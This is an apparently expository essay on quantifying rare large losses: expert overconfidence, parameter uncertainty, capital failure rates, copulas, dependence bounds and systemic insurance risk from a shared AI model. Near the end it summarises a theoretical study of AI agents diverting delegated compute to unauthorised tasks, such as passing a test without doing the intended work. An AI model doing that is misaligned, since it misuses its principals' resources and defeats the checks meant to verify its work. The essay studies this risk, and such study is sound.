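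Financial executives have done worse at forecasting stock market returns, a subject close to their work. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013), in *Managerial Miscalibration*, collected more than 13,000 of these executives' forecasts. Their 80% ranges contained the actual return 36% of the time.

Training improves the ranges people give for uncertain quantities, but may not improve them enough. In *A progress report on the training of probability assessors*, Alpert and Raiffa (1982) asked students for 98% ranges, which should miss the true value 2% of the time. The students' ranges missed it roughly 40% of the time at first, and about 20% of the time after the students had seen their results and tried again.

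The form of the question also affects how overconfident experts are. *Reducing overconfidence in the interval judgments of experts* (Speirs-Bridge et al., 2010) tested a four-step procedure in which experts gave a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess, and then stated how confident they were that the range contained the truth. Across three studies, 79 specialists made predictions about infectious diseases or marine invertebrates. Their 80% ranges contained the truth 68% of the time, which is still overconfident but much better than usual.

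In the IDEA protocol, experts answer privately, discuss their reasons, and answer again, and then the analyst averages the second answers. Hemming and colleagues (2018) tried it with 76 participants who predicted 14 quantities about Australia's Great Barrier Reef. The group averages almost always beat the individuals, and discussion improved the results further. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) follows the same protocol for AI risks.

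These hit rates are only a rough guide to how well an expert on rare losses would do. Researchers can check answers to trivia questions and reef surveys soon afterwards, but someone who estimates the cost of a once-a-decade incident may never get enough feedback to learn from.

### An overconfident expert in the example

If the expert's 90% ranges contain the true value only 70% of the time, the analyst can treat $1 million and $100 million as the 15th and 85th percentiles. The median stays at $10 million, but sigma rises to 2.2. The table applies the same correction to other hit rates.

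| How often the stated range holds the truth | Sigma | Mean | 99.9th percentile | Chance of more than $1 billion, given an incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.40 | $26.6 million | $756 million | 0.05% |
| 80% | 1.80 | $50 million | $2.6 billion | 0.5% |
| 70% | 2.22 | $118 million | $9.6 billion | 1.9% |
| 50% | 3.41 | $3.4 billion | $380 billion | 8.9% |

The board's limit corresponds to a 1% chance that an incident costs more than $1 billion, so the board should reject the risk if the expert's hit rate is below about 76%. Using the four-step procedure could turn a rejection into an acceptance. Its 80% ranges were too narrow by a factor of about 1.3, and a 90% range that is too narrow by the same factor would contain the true value about 80% of the time, which is above the 76% threshold.

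At a hit rate of 50%, the stated range would be 41% as wide as it should be on the logarithmic scale. Soll and Klayman (2004) found similarly large errors in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, with ranges sometimes only 40% as wide as necessary. The recorded cyber losses within each revenue band also imply sigmas of about 2.0 to 3.1, so a sigma of 2.2 isn't extreme for this kind of loss.

The correction is still crude. It assumes that the expert misses equally often on both sides and that a lognormal is the right shape. Some misses happen because a range is in the wrong place rather than too narrow, and then the median should move as well. The $380 billion figure is best read as a warning about how sensitive the tail is, and few analysts would present it to a board as an estimate.

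### Averaging over two values of sigma

If an analyst can't tell whether the expert is well calibrated, the simplest alternative to picking one row of the table is a mixture, in which the program chooses sigma at random from several values before it draws the loss.

If sigma is equally likely to be 1.4 or 2.2, the chance that an incident costs more than $1 billion is the average of 0.05% and 1.9%, or about 1%, which is right at the board's limit. The 99.9th percentile is $6 billion. Running the simulation with the average sigma, 1.8, would give a chance of only 0.55%.

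Nearly all of the mixture's tail comes from the larger sigma. Even if the analyst gives it a weight of 10%, the chance of a billion-dollar loss is 0.24%, almost five times the chance with a sigma of 1.4 alone. It is therefore more useful to ask how plausible a much larger sigma is than to argue about whether 1.4 is the best single estimate.

This mixture also doubles the chance of exceeding $100 million, from 5% to 10%, because it assumes that the expert's range may be too narrow. But a 90% range for the next loss should already reflect every source of uncertainty, including uncertainty about sigma. If the expert's range does, widening it counts that uncertainty twice.

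But the shape of the tail still changes. An even mixture of two lognormals with sigmas of about 1.06 and 1.68 matches the expert's range exactly and has the same $10 million median. It gives a 0.15% chance of a loss above $1 billion, three times the single lognormal's figure, because on a log scale a mixture of normal curves with different widths has more probability near its centre and far out in its tails than one normal curve with the same 90% range.

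### Ten recorded losses

Now suppose the firm has no expert but has records of ten past incidents. The losses have a geometric mean of $10 million, which is the usual estimate of a lognormal's median. The standard deviation of their logarithms, calculated with a divisor of n − 1, is 1.4. An analyst who plugs these estimates into a lognormal gets the familiar 99.9th percentile of $756 million.

Ten losses can't determine sigma that precisely, so a Bayesian analyst averages over the values it might have. The analyst starts with a prior, a distribution for the parameters chosen without using the data. The standard uninformative prior is flat in the logarithm of the median and gives sigma a density proportional to 1/sigma, so sigma is as likely to lie between 0.5 and 1 as between 1 and 2. The analyst then averages the lognormals for all combinations of median and sigma, weighting each by its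 plausibility given the prior and the data. The result is the predictive distribution, which describes the next loss.

For lognormal losses, the average has an exact form:

- next loss = M × e^(T × s × √(1 + 1/n))

M is the estimated median, s is the estimated sigma, n is the number of recorded losses, and T is a random draw from a t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. The t distribution arises from averaging normal distributions of many different widths, and the square root allows for error in the estimated median. The loss therefore has a log-t distribution, which appeared earlier as an alternative to the lognormal but here follows from the lognormal itself once the analyst accounts for uncertainty in the parameters.

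With ten losses, T has nine degrees of freedom and its 99.9th percentile is 4.30, compared with 3.09 for a normal distribution. The 99.9th percentile of the loss is then $10 million × e^(4.30 × 1.4 × 1.049), or about $5.5 billion. The next table keeps the same estimates and varies only the number of losses used to calculate them.

| Recorded losses | 95th percentile | 99th percentile | 99.9th percentile | Chance of more than $1 billion, given an incident |
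|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $148 million | $630 million | $5.5 billion | 0.6% |
| 20 | $119 million | $382 million | $1.7 billion | 0.23% |
| 50 | $107 million | $300 million | $1.0 billion | 0.10% |
| 100 | $103 million | $278 million | $870 million | 0.07% |
| Parameters known exactly | $100 million | $260 million | $756 million | 0.05% |

Uncertainty about the parameters has a larger effect further into the tail. When the parameters are estimated from ten records, accounting for their uncertainty raises the 95th percentile of loss by about half and multiplies the 99.9th by seven, compared with plug-in estimates, which treat the parameters as known. With 100 records, the plug-in 95th percentile is almost right, but the chance of a billion-dollar loss is still nearly 50% higher than the plug-in estimate.

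### Why the mean becomes infinite

The predictive distribution has an infinite mean, although each lognormal in the average has a finite one. The mean of a lognormal is its median times e^(sigma²/2). With ten records, the plausibility of a large sigma falls only in proportion to sigma^(−10). A sigma of 10 is about a thousand times less plausible than a sigma of 5, but its mean loss is nearly 20 quadrillion times larger. Larger sigmas therefore contribute more and more to the average, which grows without limit.

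More data don't remove the problem. With 1,000 records, the plausibility falls like sigma to the power −1,000, but the exponential eventually grows faster than the plausibility falls. The economist Martin Weitzman used the same mathematics in an argument about climate catastrophe.

Setting a maximum loss makes the mean finite, as it did for the Pareto tails, but the mean then depends on the maximum chosen. With ten records, the mean is about $88 million if losses are capped at $1 trillion and about $250 million if they are capped at $100 trillion. An analyst who started with a thin-tailed lognormal and ten data points therefore has the same problem choosing a maximum as one who assumed a tail index of 1 or less.

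### How often fitted capital proves too small

Parameter uncertainty matters to actuaries because insurers usually use a distribution fitted to past losses to calculate how much capital to hold. The aim is to hold enough that losses will rarely exceed it, and European rules set the acceptable chance of insolvency at 0.5% a year.

A simulation can check whether capital set from a fitted distribution is enough. The researcher chooses true parameters, draws ten losses, fits a distribution to them, and sets capital at a high percentile of the fit. The researcher then draws one more loss from the true distribution, records whether it exceeds the capital, and repeats this many times. If the method works, capital set at the 99.9th percentile will be too small once in 1,000 trials.

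Capital set at the fitted 99.9th percentile is too small more often than the intended 0.1% of the time, because the parameters are estimated from limited data. *Failure probability under parameter uncertainty* (Gerrard and Tsanakas, 2010) gives an exact formula for the failure rate when losses are lognormal, so no simulation is needed. With ten recorded losses, the capital is too small 1.04% of the time, about ten times the intended rate. The failure rate is 0.42% with 20 losses, 0.20% with 50 and 0.14% with 100.

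These rates don't depend on the true median or sigma. If sigma is larger, both the true losses and the fitted percentile spread out in proportion on the logarithmic scale, so the chance that one exceeds the other doesn't change. For the same reason, a fat tail doesn't necessarily make the problem worse. An exponential distribution and a Pareto distribution with a known starting point have identical failure rates, because taking logarithms turns the Pareto into an exponential. With ten losses, both fail 0.52% of the time against a target of 0.1%. This is lower than the lognormal's rate, probably because they have one unknown parameter instead of two.

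Correcting for parameter uncertainty adds more capital when the tail is heavier. In *Practical aspects of modelling parameter uncertainty for risk capital calculation*, Blanco and Weng calculated capital at the 99.5th percentile for several samples of ten losses. Allowing for uncertain parameters raised the required capital by 11% for a lognormal sample with an estimated sigma of about 0.10, by 21% for one with a sigma of 0.19, and by 159% for a Pareto sample. In the running example, which has a sigma of 1.4, the correction raises the 99.5th percentile from $368 million to $1.2 billion. An insurer with stable claims can almost ignore the correction, but a firm that faces losses spread over several orders of magnitude can't.

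The estimation method also matters. Most software uses maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the observed losses most probable. When Gerrard and Tsanakas used it to fit a Weibull, another common loss distribution, to ten losses, later losses exceeded the capital set at the fitted 99.9th percentile 3.2% of the time. An alternative method reduced this to 1.3%.

Climate scientists have found the same bias in estimates of extreme weather. Following extreme value theory, they often fit the generalized extreme value distribution to the largest observation in each year. *Reducing reliability bias in assessments of extreme weather risk using calibrating priors* (Jewson, Sweeting and Jewson, 2025) reports that when the distribution was fitted to 50 years of data, the estimated 200-year level was exceeded more than twice as often as it should be. *Maximum Likelihood and Calibrating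 Prior Prediction Reliability Bias Reference Charts* (2025) covers 18 distributions. In one case with ten data points, events with a fitted probability of one in 500 happened in more than one in 20 trials.

Banks have little incentive to allow for parameter uncertainty, because doing so raises their capital charge. *Estimation of Operational Risk Capital Charge under Parameter Uncertainty* (2009) calls this an "unpleasant consequence" and notes that banks commonly ignore the uncertainty when they calculate capital at the 99.9th percentile.

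Gerrard and Tsanakas compare two remedies. The first is for a regulator to demand a higher percentile from firms with fewer records. For exponential losses and ten records, a firm would have to aim for 99.995% to achieve 99.9%. The second, which they prefer, is to keep the percentile and replace the fitted distribution with the predictive one. With the 1/sigma prior, the next loss exceeds capital set at the predictive 99.9th percentile exactly 0.1% of the time, for the lognormal and many other families. The procedure that produced the $5.5 billion in the example therefore has the intended failure rate if losses really are lognormal.

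### Does the prior drive the tail?

One objection is that this method only moves the arbitrary choice from sigma to the prior. With ten losses, the 99.9th percentile is $11 billion if the analyst treats all values of sigma as equally likely beforehand, instead of using 1/sigma, and $3.2 billion if the prior is 1/sigma², which is also a textbook choice. All three priors are meant to be uninformative. With 100 losses they would give between $850 million and $890 million, so the choice of prior matters most when records are scarce, which is when analysts most need the method.

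An analyst can test a prior by checking how often the resulting capital fails. Gerrard and Tsanakas give a simple formula for the exponential distribution, where the corresponding three priors are flat, 1/theta and 1/theta², and theta is the mean loss. With ten losses and a target of 0.1%, capital fails 0.05% of the time under the flat prior, 0.1% under 1/theta and 0.19% under 1/theta². An analyst can use 1/theta because it makes the failure rate match the target, without believing that it describes the world.

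Jewson and colleagues call such a device a calibrating prior, and illustrate its value with the example of a government that manages 1,000 independent flood defences. If each has a 1% chance of failing in a year, the government can plan for ten failures a year. The government should expect more than ten if engineers estimated the 1% with a plug-in fit.

The lognormal has an exact calibrating prior, but the generalized Pareto, which analysts use for peaks over threshold, has none when its shape parameter is unknown. In *The predictive discrepancy* (2026), Sweeting and Jewson propose choosing the prior that minimises the overall gap between predicted and actual frequencies. The analyst can give extra weight to extreme events. This method recovers the exact prior where there is one. With several parameters, however, the best prior usually depends on the data, which makes it harder to interpret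 as what the analyst knew beforehand. Sweeting and Jewson accept that the result may not have a strict Bayesian interpretation and justify the method by how well it predicts.

This is a good defence of the predictive percentiles, but not of the mean. An analyst might exclude sigmas above 3 as absurd, since the ten losses give them a combined probability of less than 1%. The mean loss is then $57 million. Excluding only sigmas above 4 gives $110 million, and excluding only those above 5 gives about $720 million. The data aren't enough to determine which limit is right, but the choice barely affects the percentiles.

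The guarantee also assumes that the losses are independent and that the analyst has picked the right family of distributions. Gerrard and Tsanakas acknowledge that their failure rates may be a best case, because the rates leave out uncertainty about the model. An analyst who has an expert but no records can calibrate the prior only against the expert's past hit rate.

### Two loops instead of one

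For most models the predictive distribution has no neat formula, so the analyst simulates it. Nested simulation uses two loops. The outer loop draws the parameters and the inner loop draws losses, which keeps ignorance and chance apart. With the ten recorded losses, it goes like this:

1. Draw a value of sigma. The program takes a random number C from a chi-squared distribution with nine degrees of freedom and sets sigma to 1.4 × √(9/C).
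2. Draw the median. Its logarithm comes from a normal distribution centred on the logarithm of $10 million, with a standard deviation of sigma/√10.
3. Simulate 10,000 years with these two values and plot a loss exceedance curve.
4. Return to the first step and repeat, say, 1,000 times.

Averaging the 1,000 resulting curves gives the predictive curve, with its 0.6% chance that an incident costs more than $1 billion. The separate curves show how much that probability depends on sigma. About 90% of the draws put sigma between 1.0 and 2.3. With the median held at $10 million for simplicity, the chance of a billion-dollar loss is about one in 300,000 at the lower end of that range and one in 44 at the upper end. Roughly one curve in eight exceeds the board's limit.

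A single loop that draws new parameters for every simulated year produces the same average curve as nested simulation with much less computing, because each inner loop of a nested simulation needs enough simulated years to give a usable tail. Murray and colleagues use the single loop, which is enough for a decision that depends only on the overall probability of a large loss. But a board that sees only the average can't tell whether 0.6% is a well-established figure or a blend of one in 300,000 and one in 44. If it is a blend, the board might prefer to pay for better data before deciding.

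The first step is easy to get wrong. The analyst has an estimate of sigma and needs to work back to the true value. If the true sigma is 1.4, estimates from ten losses will scatter around 1.4 in a known way, but drawing sigma from that scatter does the calculation in the wrong direction. *Parameter uncertainty for integrated risk capital calculations based on normally distributed subrisks* (Fröhlich and Weng, 2017) tested this mistake on normal losses with a known mean and ten observations. Capital meant to fail 0.5% of the time failed 0.78% of the time. Dividing by the random number instead of multiplying by it, as in the recipe above, fixes the error. *Modelling parameter uncertainty for risk capital calculation* (Fröhlich and Weng, 2015) showed that bootstrapping, which refits the model to artificial datasets and is probably the most popular method, isn't adequate for this purpose either.

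Handling parameter uncertainty correctly for each input doesn't guarantee the right capital for the total. Fröhlich and Weng added two independent normal risks of equal size, using ten observations of each and the prior that is exact for either risk alone. Capital meant to be insufficient 0.5% of the time was insufficient only 0.18% of the time, so it was higher than necessary. The error nearly vanished when one risk was ten times larger than the other. They derived a correction for normal risks, but models of large losses seldom consist of these.

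When a year can contain many incidents, how often the program redraws the parameters also matters. Suppose a firm has 100 incidents a year and sigma is equally likely to be 1.4 or 2.2. If the program draws sigma once per year, annual losses average $2.7 billion in half the years and $11.8 billion in the other half. If it draws a new sigma for each incident, every year contains a mix of both values and the expected loss is about $7.2 billion every year. The second method treats uncertainty about sigma as random variation that averages out over many incidents. But if the analyst has underestimated sigma, the estimate is too low for all 100 incidents.

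## Assumed independence between inputs

A program that draws a new sigma for every incident treats the analyst's errors about sigma as independent. Most simulations also draw their other inputs independently unless the analyst specifies otherwise, so a high value of one doesn't make a high value of another more likely.

Wrongly assuming that inputs are independent usually makes the far tail too thin, whether the model multiplies the inputs or adds them. The assumption also lowers the mean if the model multiplies them. Adding them leaves the mean unchanged, but the assumption can then exaggerate the chance of a moderate loss.

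### Multiplied factors

Suppose the analyst models the loss in the example as the product of four lognormal factors. At the median values, an intruder copies 1,000 customer records an hour and goes unnoticed for 100 hours, one record in ten leads to a claim, and each claim costs $1,000. The product of these medians is $10 million. Each factor has a sigma of 0.7, so the top of its 90% range is ten times the bottom.

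If the factors are independent, the variances of their logarithms add, and the total sigma is √(4 × 0.7²), or 1.4. The loss then has exactly the lognormal distribution from the example.

But an intruder who goes unnoticed for weeks has probably met weak monitoring, which also makes it easier to copy records quickly. A large theft attracts lawyers, so more of the victims claim. Correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relationship, from −1 to 1, and is 0 if they are independent. If each of n factors has a sigma of s, and the logarithms of every pair have a correlation of r:

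- total sigma = s × √(n × (1 + (n − 1) × r))

| Correlation between logarithms | Total sigma | Mean | 95th percentile | 99.9th percentile | Chance of more than $1 billion, given an incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.40 | $26.6 million | $100 million | $756 million | 0.05% |
| 0.2 | 1.77 | $48 million | $184 million | $2.4 billion | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.21 | $116 million | $381 million | $9.3 billion | 1.9% |
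| 1 | 2.80 | $504 million | $1 billion | $57 billion | 5% |

The median is $10 million in every row. With a correlation of 0.5, the 99.9th percentile rises from 76 times the median to about 935 times. The board would reject the risk if the correlation were above about one-third, even with the estimates for each factor unchanged.

Splitting the loss into more factors makes the problem worse because there are more pairs to correlate. Eight independent factors with a sigma of 0.495 each also give a total sigma of 1.4. With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, the total is 2.97, compared with 2.21 for four factors. Methods such as FAIR encourage splitting because people find small quantities easier to estimate.

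Some factors move in opposite directions. In Jacobs's cost model, for example, larger breaches cost less per record. If every pair of the four factors had a correlation of −0.1, the chance of a billion-dollar loss would fall from one in 2,000 to about one in 24,000.

An expert who gives a range for the whole loss has, in principle, already allowed for relationships between the inputs. The analyst can therefore ask for that range too and compare it with the simulated one. If the simulated range is much narrower, the independence assumption is a likely cause.

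### Added losses

Suppose a firm suffers ten incidents in a year, each with the lognormal severity from the example. If all ten losses fall at the same percentile, the 99.9th percentile of the total is ten times $756 million, or $7.6 billion.

If the ten losses are independent, the total with a 0.1% chance of being exceeded is only about $2.1 billion. With heavy-tailed losses, an extreme total usually consists of one enormous loss and nine ordinary ones. *Risk sharing for background risk models with infinite mean* (Miao, Chen and Li, 2026) calls this the principle of a single big jump. Because any of the ten incidents could produce the enormous loss, the chance of an extreme total is about ten times the chance that a given incident is that large. The single loss must therefore have a 0.01% chance of being exceeded, which puts it at $1.83 billion. The other nine add $240 million on average,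 for a total of $2.07 billion.

A lower bound provides a simple check on the approximation. The largest of the ten losses alone has a 0.1% chance of exceeding $1.82 billion, so the 99.9th percentile of the total must be at least that high. Allowing for variation in the other nine losses raises the estimate to $2.1 billion. If the logarithms of the losses have a correlation of 0.5, a similar calculation gives about $4.1 billion.

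The mean of the total is $266 million in all three cases, because dependence never changes the mean of a sum. Dependence does change the rest of the curve, and can lower parts of it. The total has a more than 80% chance of exceeding $100 million when the losses are independent, because one bad incident among the ten is often enough, but only a 50% chance when they move in lockstep. A reviewer who looked only at moderate losses could conclude that independence was the cautious assumption.

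### When pooling makes the tail worse

Independence reduces the extreme total in this example because the lognormal has a finite mean and a tail that steepens. The next table shows the same calculation with the Pareto tails attached at $100 million. The figures for independent losses are again approximate.

| Tail above $100 million | 99.9th percentile, one loss | Ten independent losses | Ten losses in lockstep |
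|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | $756 million | $2.1 billion | $7.6 billion |
| Pareto, alpha 1.5 | $1.36 billion | $6.6 billion | $13.6 billion |
| Pareto, alpha 1 | $5 billion | Just over $50 billion | $50 billion |
| Pareto, alpha 0.7 | $27 billion | About $720 billion | $267 billion |

When ten losses move in lockstep, a percentile of their total is always ten times the same percentile of a single loss. If the losses are independent, an extreme percentile of the total is roughly the size of a single loss that is ten times rarer. Under a Pareto tail, that rarer loss is larger than the single-loss percentile by a factor of 10^(1/alpha), which is 4.6 when alpha is 1.5, 10 when alpha is 1, and 27 when alpha is 0.7. Ten independent risks therefore have a worse extreme total than ten copies of the same risk when alpha is below 1.

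*An unexpected stochastic dominance* (Chen, Embrechts and Wang, 2022) proves a stronger version of this result. It compares an agent who keeps one Pareto loss with an agent who takes a share of several independent ones, with the shares adding up to 100%. If the losses have an infinite mean, the second agent's loss is more likely to exceed any given threshold above the minimum loss, not only an extreme one.

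Suppose two independent losses are each at least $1 million and have a Pareto distribution with an alpha of 1. An agent who bears one of them alone has a 10% chance of paying more than $10 million, while an agent who bears half of each has an 11.5% chance. Sharing halves the size of each loss but exposes the agent to two losses instead of one, and the second effect is stronger when the tail is this fat.

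The result also covers rare disasters, in which a loss occurs only if some event triggers it, whether the losses share a trigger or have separate ones. It cannot hold at every threshold for losses with a finite mean, however they depend on each other, unless all the losses are identical. For profits the conclusion reverses, so an investor would want to spread money across research projects whose payoffs had infinite means.

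The effect can persist even when losses share a cause. Miao and colleagues studied losses that are each the product of a common factor and an individual one. They proved that if the common factor has a sufficiently fat tail, pooling never lowers any percentile, whatever the individual factors are. Every Pareto distribution with an alpha of 1 or less has a fat enough tail.

The simplest case, where the common factor is Pareto with an alpha of 1 and a minimum of 1, shows why. If an agent's individual part is B, the chance of losing more than s is B/s, capped at 100%, so any amount of B above s adds nothing to that chance. Pooling evens out B across agents, so less of it lies above s and the overall chance of exceeding s rises. Miao and colleagues note that the penalty can fail under other kinds of positive dependence.

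Besides the cyber and banking estimates, *Infinite-mean models in risk management* reports such tails for other real losses, with estimated indices of 0.6 to 0.7 for nuclear accidents, about 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta and 0.65 for detected corporate fraud. But a cap on individual losses can undo the reversal. If no single loss in the alpha 0.7 case can exceed $100 billion, the 99.9th percentile of ten independent losses falls to about $100 billion, while the lockstep figure stays at $267 billion. An insurer that caps each policy well below the extreme percentiles can therefore still benefit from pooling.

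### Copulas and tail dependence

Most dependence lies between independence and lockstep. Analysts often simulate it with a copula, a joint distribution for the percentiles of several quantities. The copula controls how the percentiles move together, while each input keeps its own distribution. Every joint distribution can be split into a copula and the individual distributions of its variables (Sklar's theorem).

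The Gaussian copula is the most familiar. In each simulated year, the program does the following:

1. Draw one standard normal number for each input, with the chosen correlations between them.
2. Convert each number to its percentile in the normal distribution.
3. Look up the loss at that percentile of the input's own distribution.

For lognormal inputs this is the same as correlating the logarithms, so the products in the first table used a Gaussian copula.

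The Student t copula adds a step in which the program divides all the normal numbers by the same random number before converting the results to percentiles of a t distribution. When the divisor is small, all the inputs move away from the centre together. With fewer degrees of freedom, the divisor varies more and joint extremes are more common.

Suppose one of two inputs exceeds a high percentile. The table shows the chance that the other exceeds the same percentile:

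| Percentile | Independent | Gaussian copula, correlation 0.5 | t copula, correlation 0.5, four degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95th | 5% | 24% | 34% |
| 99th | 1% | 13% | 29% |
| 99.9th | 0.1% | 5% | 26% |
| Limit at the extreme | 0 | 0 | 25% |

The limit in the last row is the coefficient of tail dependence. For a Gaussian copula it is zero whenever the correlation is below 1. If the correlation is 0.5 and the first normal number is 3, the second averages 1.5 and has a standard deviation of 0.87. If the first is 6, the second averages 3. The gap between the first number and the second's average has doubled from 1.5 to 3, but the standard deviation is still 0.87. Joint extremes therefore become relatively rarer further into the tail. They stay common under a t copula because a single small divisor can make both numbers extreme. Even with a correlation of zero, a t copula with four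 degrees of freedom has a tail dependence of about 8%.

*Risk Aggregation and Diversification* (2023) warns that a multivariate Gaussian can fit a dataset well "on the whole" but describe simultaneous extremes poorly, and that there are seldom enough tail observations in practice. In 1,000 pairs of losses, the expected number of pairs with both losses above their 99th percentiles is 1.3 under the Gaussian copula in the table and 2.9 under the t copula, so a record with two such pairs would be consistent with either.

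The correlation between dollar losses is a poor measure of dependence when tails are heavy. Two lognormal losses with sigmas of 0.7 and 2.8 that always rise and fall together have a correlation of only 0.15, because their relationship is far from linear and a few huge values of the second loss dominate the calculation. An analyst who saw 0.15 might reasonably, but wrongly, treat the losses as nearly independent.

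Rank correlation avoids this problem by using only the order of the values. Spearman's rank correlation is the ordinary correlation between the ranks, and it equals 1 whenever two inputs always rise together. Experts also find it easier to judge whether a bad outcome for one input usually accompanies a bad outcome for another than to estimate a correlation in dollars. But rank correlation still doesn't determine the tail. Kendall's tau, another rank measure, is the probability that two draws fall in the same order on both inputs minus the probability that they don't. It is one-third for both copulas in the table, although they differ by a factor of five at the 99.9th percentile.

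### The worst case when dependence is unknown

An analyst who can't justify any particular copula can instead estimate how large the total loss could be under any copula. *Model uncertainty and VaR aggregation* (Embrechts, Puccetti and Rüschendorf, 2013) gives bounds on a percentile of the total, which banks call the value at risk (VaR), when the distribution of each loss is known but the dependence between losses is not.

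*An Academic Response to Basel 3.5* (2014) includes an example with eight losses, roughly what a bank might use for its eight business lines. The chance that each loss exceeds x is 1/(1 + x)², a Pareto-type tail with an index of 2. The 99.9th percentile of one loss is about 31. The 99.9th percentile of the total could be anything from 31 to 465:

| Dependence between the eight losses | 99.9th percentile of the total |
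|---|---|
| Best case | 31 |
| Independent (approximate) | 96 |
| Lockstep | 245 |
| Worst case | 465 |

The worst case is nearly twice the lockstep figure, even though these losses have a finite mean. Banks nevertheless often report the lockstep figure as an upper bound and then deduct 10% to 30% for diversification, which here would leave roughly 170 to 220.

The total loss can have a higher 99.9th percentile than it does in lockstep, because a percentile depends only on where the worst 0.1% of outcomes begins. In lockstep, those outcomes include totals just above 245 and a few that are vastly larger. Suppose all eight losses are still above their own 99.9th percentiles in these outcomes, but the largest values of one now coincide with smaller values of the others. The totals become more equal, so the smallest of them rises, and the percentile rises with it.

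In 2012, Puccetti and Rüschendorf introduced the rearrangement algorithm, a numerical method for finding such arrangements, which Embrechts and colleagues developed further. The algorithm makes a table in which each column lists one loss's possible values in its worst 0.1% of cases. It reorders each column in turn so that the column's largest values fall in the rows where the other columns have the smallest totals, and repeats this until the row totals are as equal as it can make them. The smallest row total is then approximately the worst-case percentile.

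A quick upper limit on the worst-case percentile of a total is the sum of the individual expected shortfalls, where each expected shortfall is the average loss beyond that percentile. For the lognormal in the example, the expected shortfall beyond the 99.9th percentile is $1.21 billion, so the limit for ten losses is $12.1 billion. The exact worst case is about $12 billion, compared with $7.6 billion when the losses move in lockstep. If the mean is infinite, the expected shortfall is also infinite and gives no limit.

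These bounds can show that a supposed maximum is too low, but they are usually too wide to support a decision. For the ten lognormal losses, they put the 99.9th percentile between $756 million and $12 billion. *Robust risk aggregation with neural networks* (2018) describes bounds that use no information about dependence as "impractically far apart". Researchers have narrowed them by adding information, such as a limit on the variance of the total or a partly specified common factor. Knowing the correlation may not help narrow them, because the worst case depends on how losses combine in the tail. According to *An Academic Response to Basel 3.5*, even uncorrelated or mildly correlated losses may reach the worst case.

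### Common causes

The analyst can instead model the cause of the dependence. If a firm's weak monitoring raises several factors at once, the analyst can add monitoring quality as an input and have the program draw it first. The program can then draw the other factors independently, given that value.

In the four-factor loss, the common cause can move all the factors up or down together. If one standard deviation of the common cause multiplies each factor by 1.64, and each factor also has independent variation of the same size, then each keeps its sigma of 0.7 and every pair has a correlation of 0.5. The 99.9th percentile is again $9.3 billion. But the expert is now asked how much longer, faster and costlier a theft becomes when monitoring is weak, which is a more concrete question. Because the common cause affects all four factors, one standard deviation of it multiplies the loss by about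 seven.

A common cause can also affect both how often incidents happen and how large they are. Suppose a firm has weak controls in half of all years. In those years, the chance of an incident is 18%, and the chance that an incident costs more than $1 billion is 0.1%. In the other years, the chances are 2% and practically zero. The averages across years are the familiar 10% and 0.05%, and multiplying them gives a 0.005% yearly chance of a loss above $1 billion. The correct figure is half of 18% × 0.1%, or 0.009%, because most incidents happen in the years with weak controls, when they are more likely to be that large.

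The expert's range needs no such correction if it describes the loss given that an incident has happened. Nine in ten incidents occur in weak years, so an expert who thinks about actual incidents will give those years more weight. The error arises when the expert pictures an incident under average conditions.

With several incidents a year, the connection between frequency and severity changes annual totals even if the average severity in each kind of year is right. If half of years are weak, with 15 incidents averaging $30 million, and the rest have 5 averaging $10 million, annual losses average $250 million. Drawing frequency and severity separately lowers that average to $200 million, and the worst combination, with average losses of $450 million, occurs in a quarter of years instead of half. Frequency and severity can also move in opposite directions. A firm that starts recording minor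 incidents will have more incidents and a lower average loss.

### One AI model with many customers

When a company sells an AI model to thousands of customers, their losses can have a common cause. If one customer's agent deletes a database because of an unusual instruction, an insurer learns little about the next customer. But a faulty update to the model can affect all of them in the same week.

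Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, represent this with a single yes-or-no variable that all customers share. With probability q, the shared model fails and every customer's claim comes from a "systemic" distribution. Otherwise, claims come from separate, independent distributions. As the number of customers grows, the variance of the average claim does not shrink to zero. It approaches:

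- q × (1 − q) × (average claim in a shared failure − average ordinary claim)²

A hypothetical insurer with 100,000 customers shows the effect on a loss curve. In an ordinary year, each customer has a 1% chance of a $100,000 claim, so the expected cost is $1,000 per customer. There is also a 1% chance of a shared failure that costs every customer $50,000. The 1% chance of a shared failure and the $50,000 loss match figures that Xu and colleagues use to illustrate scale, and neither is an estimate from claims data.

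An analyst could give each customer the right distribution but draw the customers independently, as if the model could fail for one without failing for the rest. The expected total is the same either way:

| | Failures drawn separately for each customer | One failure shared by all |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total | $149 million | $149 million |
| 99.9th percentile | $160 million | $5 billion |
| Chance of more than $1 billion in a year | Practically zero | 1% |

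In 99 years out of 100, claims under the shared model total about $100 million and vary by only a few million. In the remaining year they total $5 billion. The loss exceedance curve drops steeply near $100 million, runs flat at 1% until $5 billion, and then drops to zero. The insurer could collect premiums that match its average annual loss for decades and still be unable to pay the claims when the failure came.

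Signing up more customers doesn't protect the insurer against a shared failure. Xu and colleagues prove that if the insurer holds less per customer than the average claim in a shared failure, its chance of ruin in a large portfolio is at least q. In the example, it would need to hold almost $50,000 per customer, over 30 times the expected claim. They conclude that insurers need limits, exclusions, reinsurance or a public backstop for the shared part of the risk, while ordinary failures can remain in a private pool.

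To illustrate the scale, they calculate that with q at 1% and an average loss of $50,000, the shared failure adds $50 million for 100,000 customers, $500 million for a million and $5 billion for ten million. These are expected yearly amounts, already multiplied by q, and are easy to mistake for the cost of the event itself. That cost would be 100 times as high, at $5 billion, $50 billion and $500 billion.

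The probability of a shared failure may also depend on how people use the technology. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which firms delegate computing capacity to AI agents, which may divert some of it to an unauthorised task, such as passing a test without doing the intended work. As total diversion rises, an economy-wide loss becomes more likely. This reduces the expected reward from useful work, which can lead to still more diversion. Pinter asked several AI models for plausible parameter values, and their central answers implied that this feedback is small for now. But in a model like this, an analyst who holds q fixed while the number of agents grows could understate the risk.

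Data on ordinary claims provide little information about q. The insurer in the example handles about 1,000 claims in a normal year, enough to estimate the ordinary claim rate quite precisely, but each year provides only one observation of whether the shared model failed. Ten years without a failure would still be consistent with a q of 25% at the 5% significance level. A board that accepts at most a 0.1% yearly chance of losing more than $1 billion needs q to be below 0.1%.

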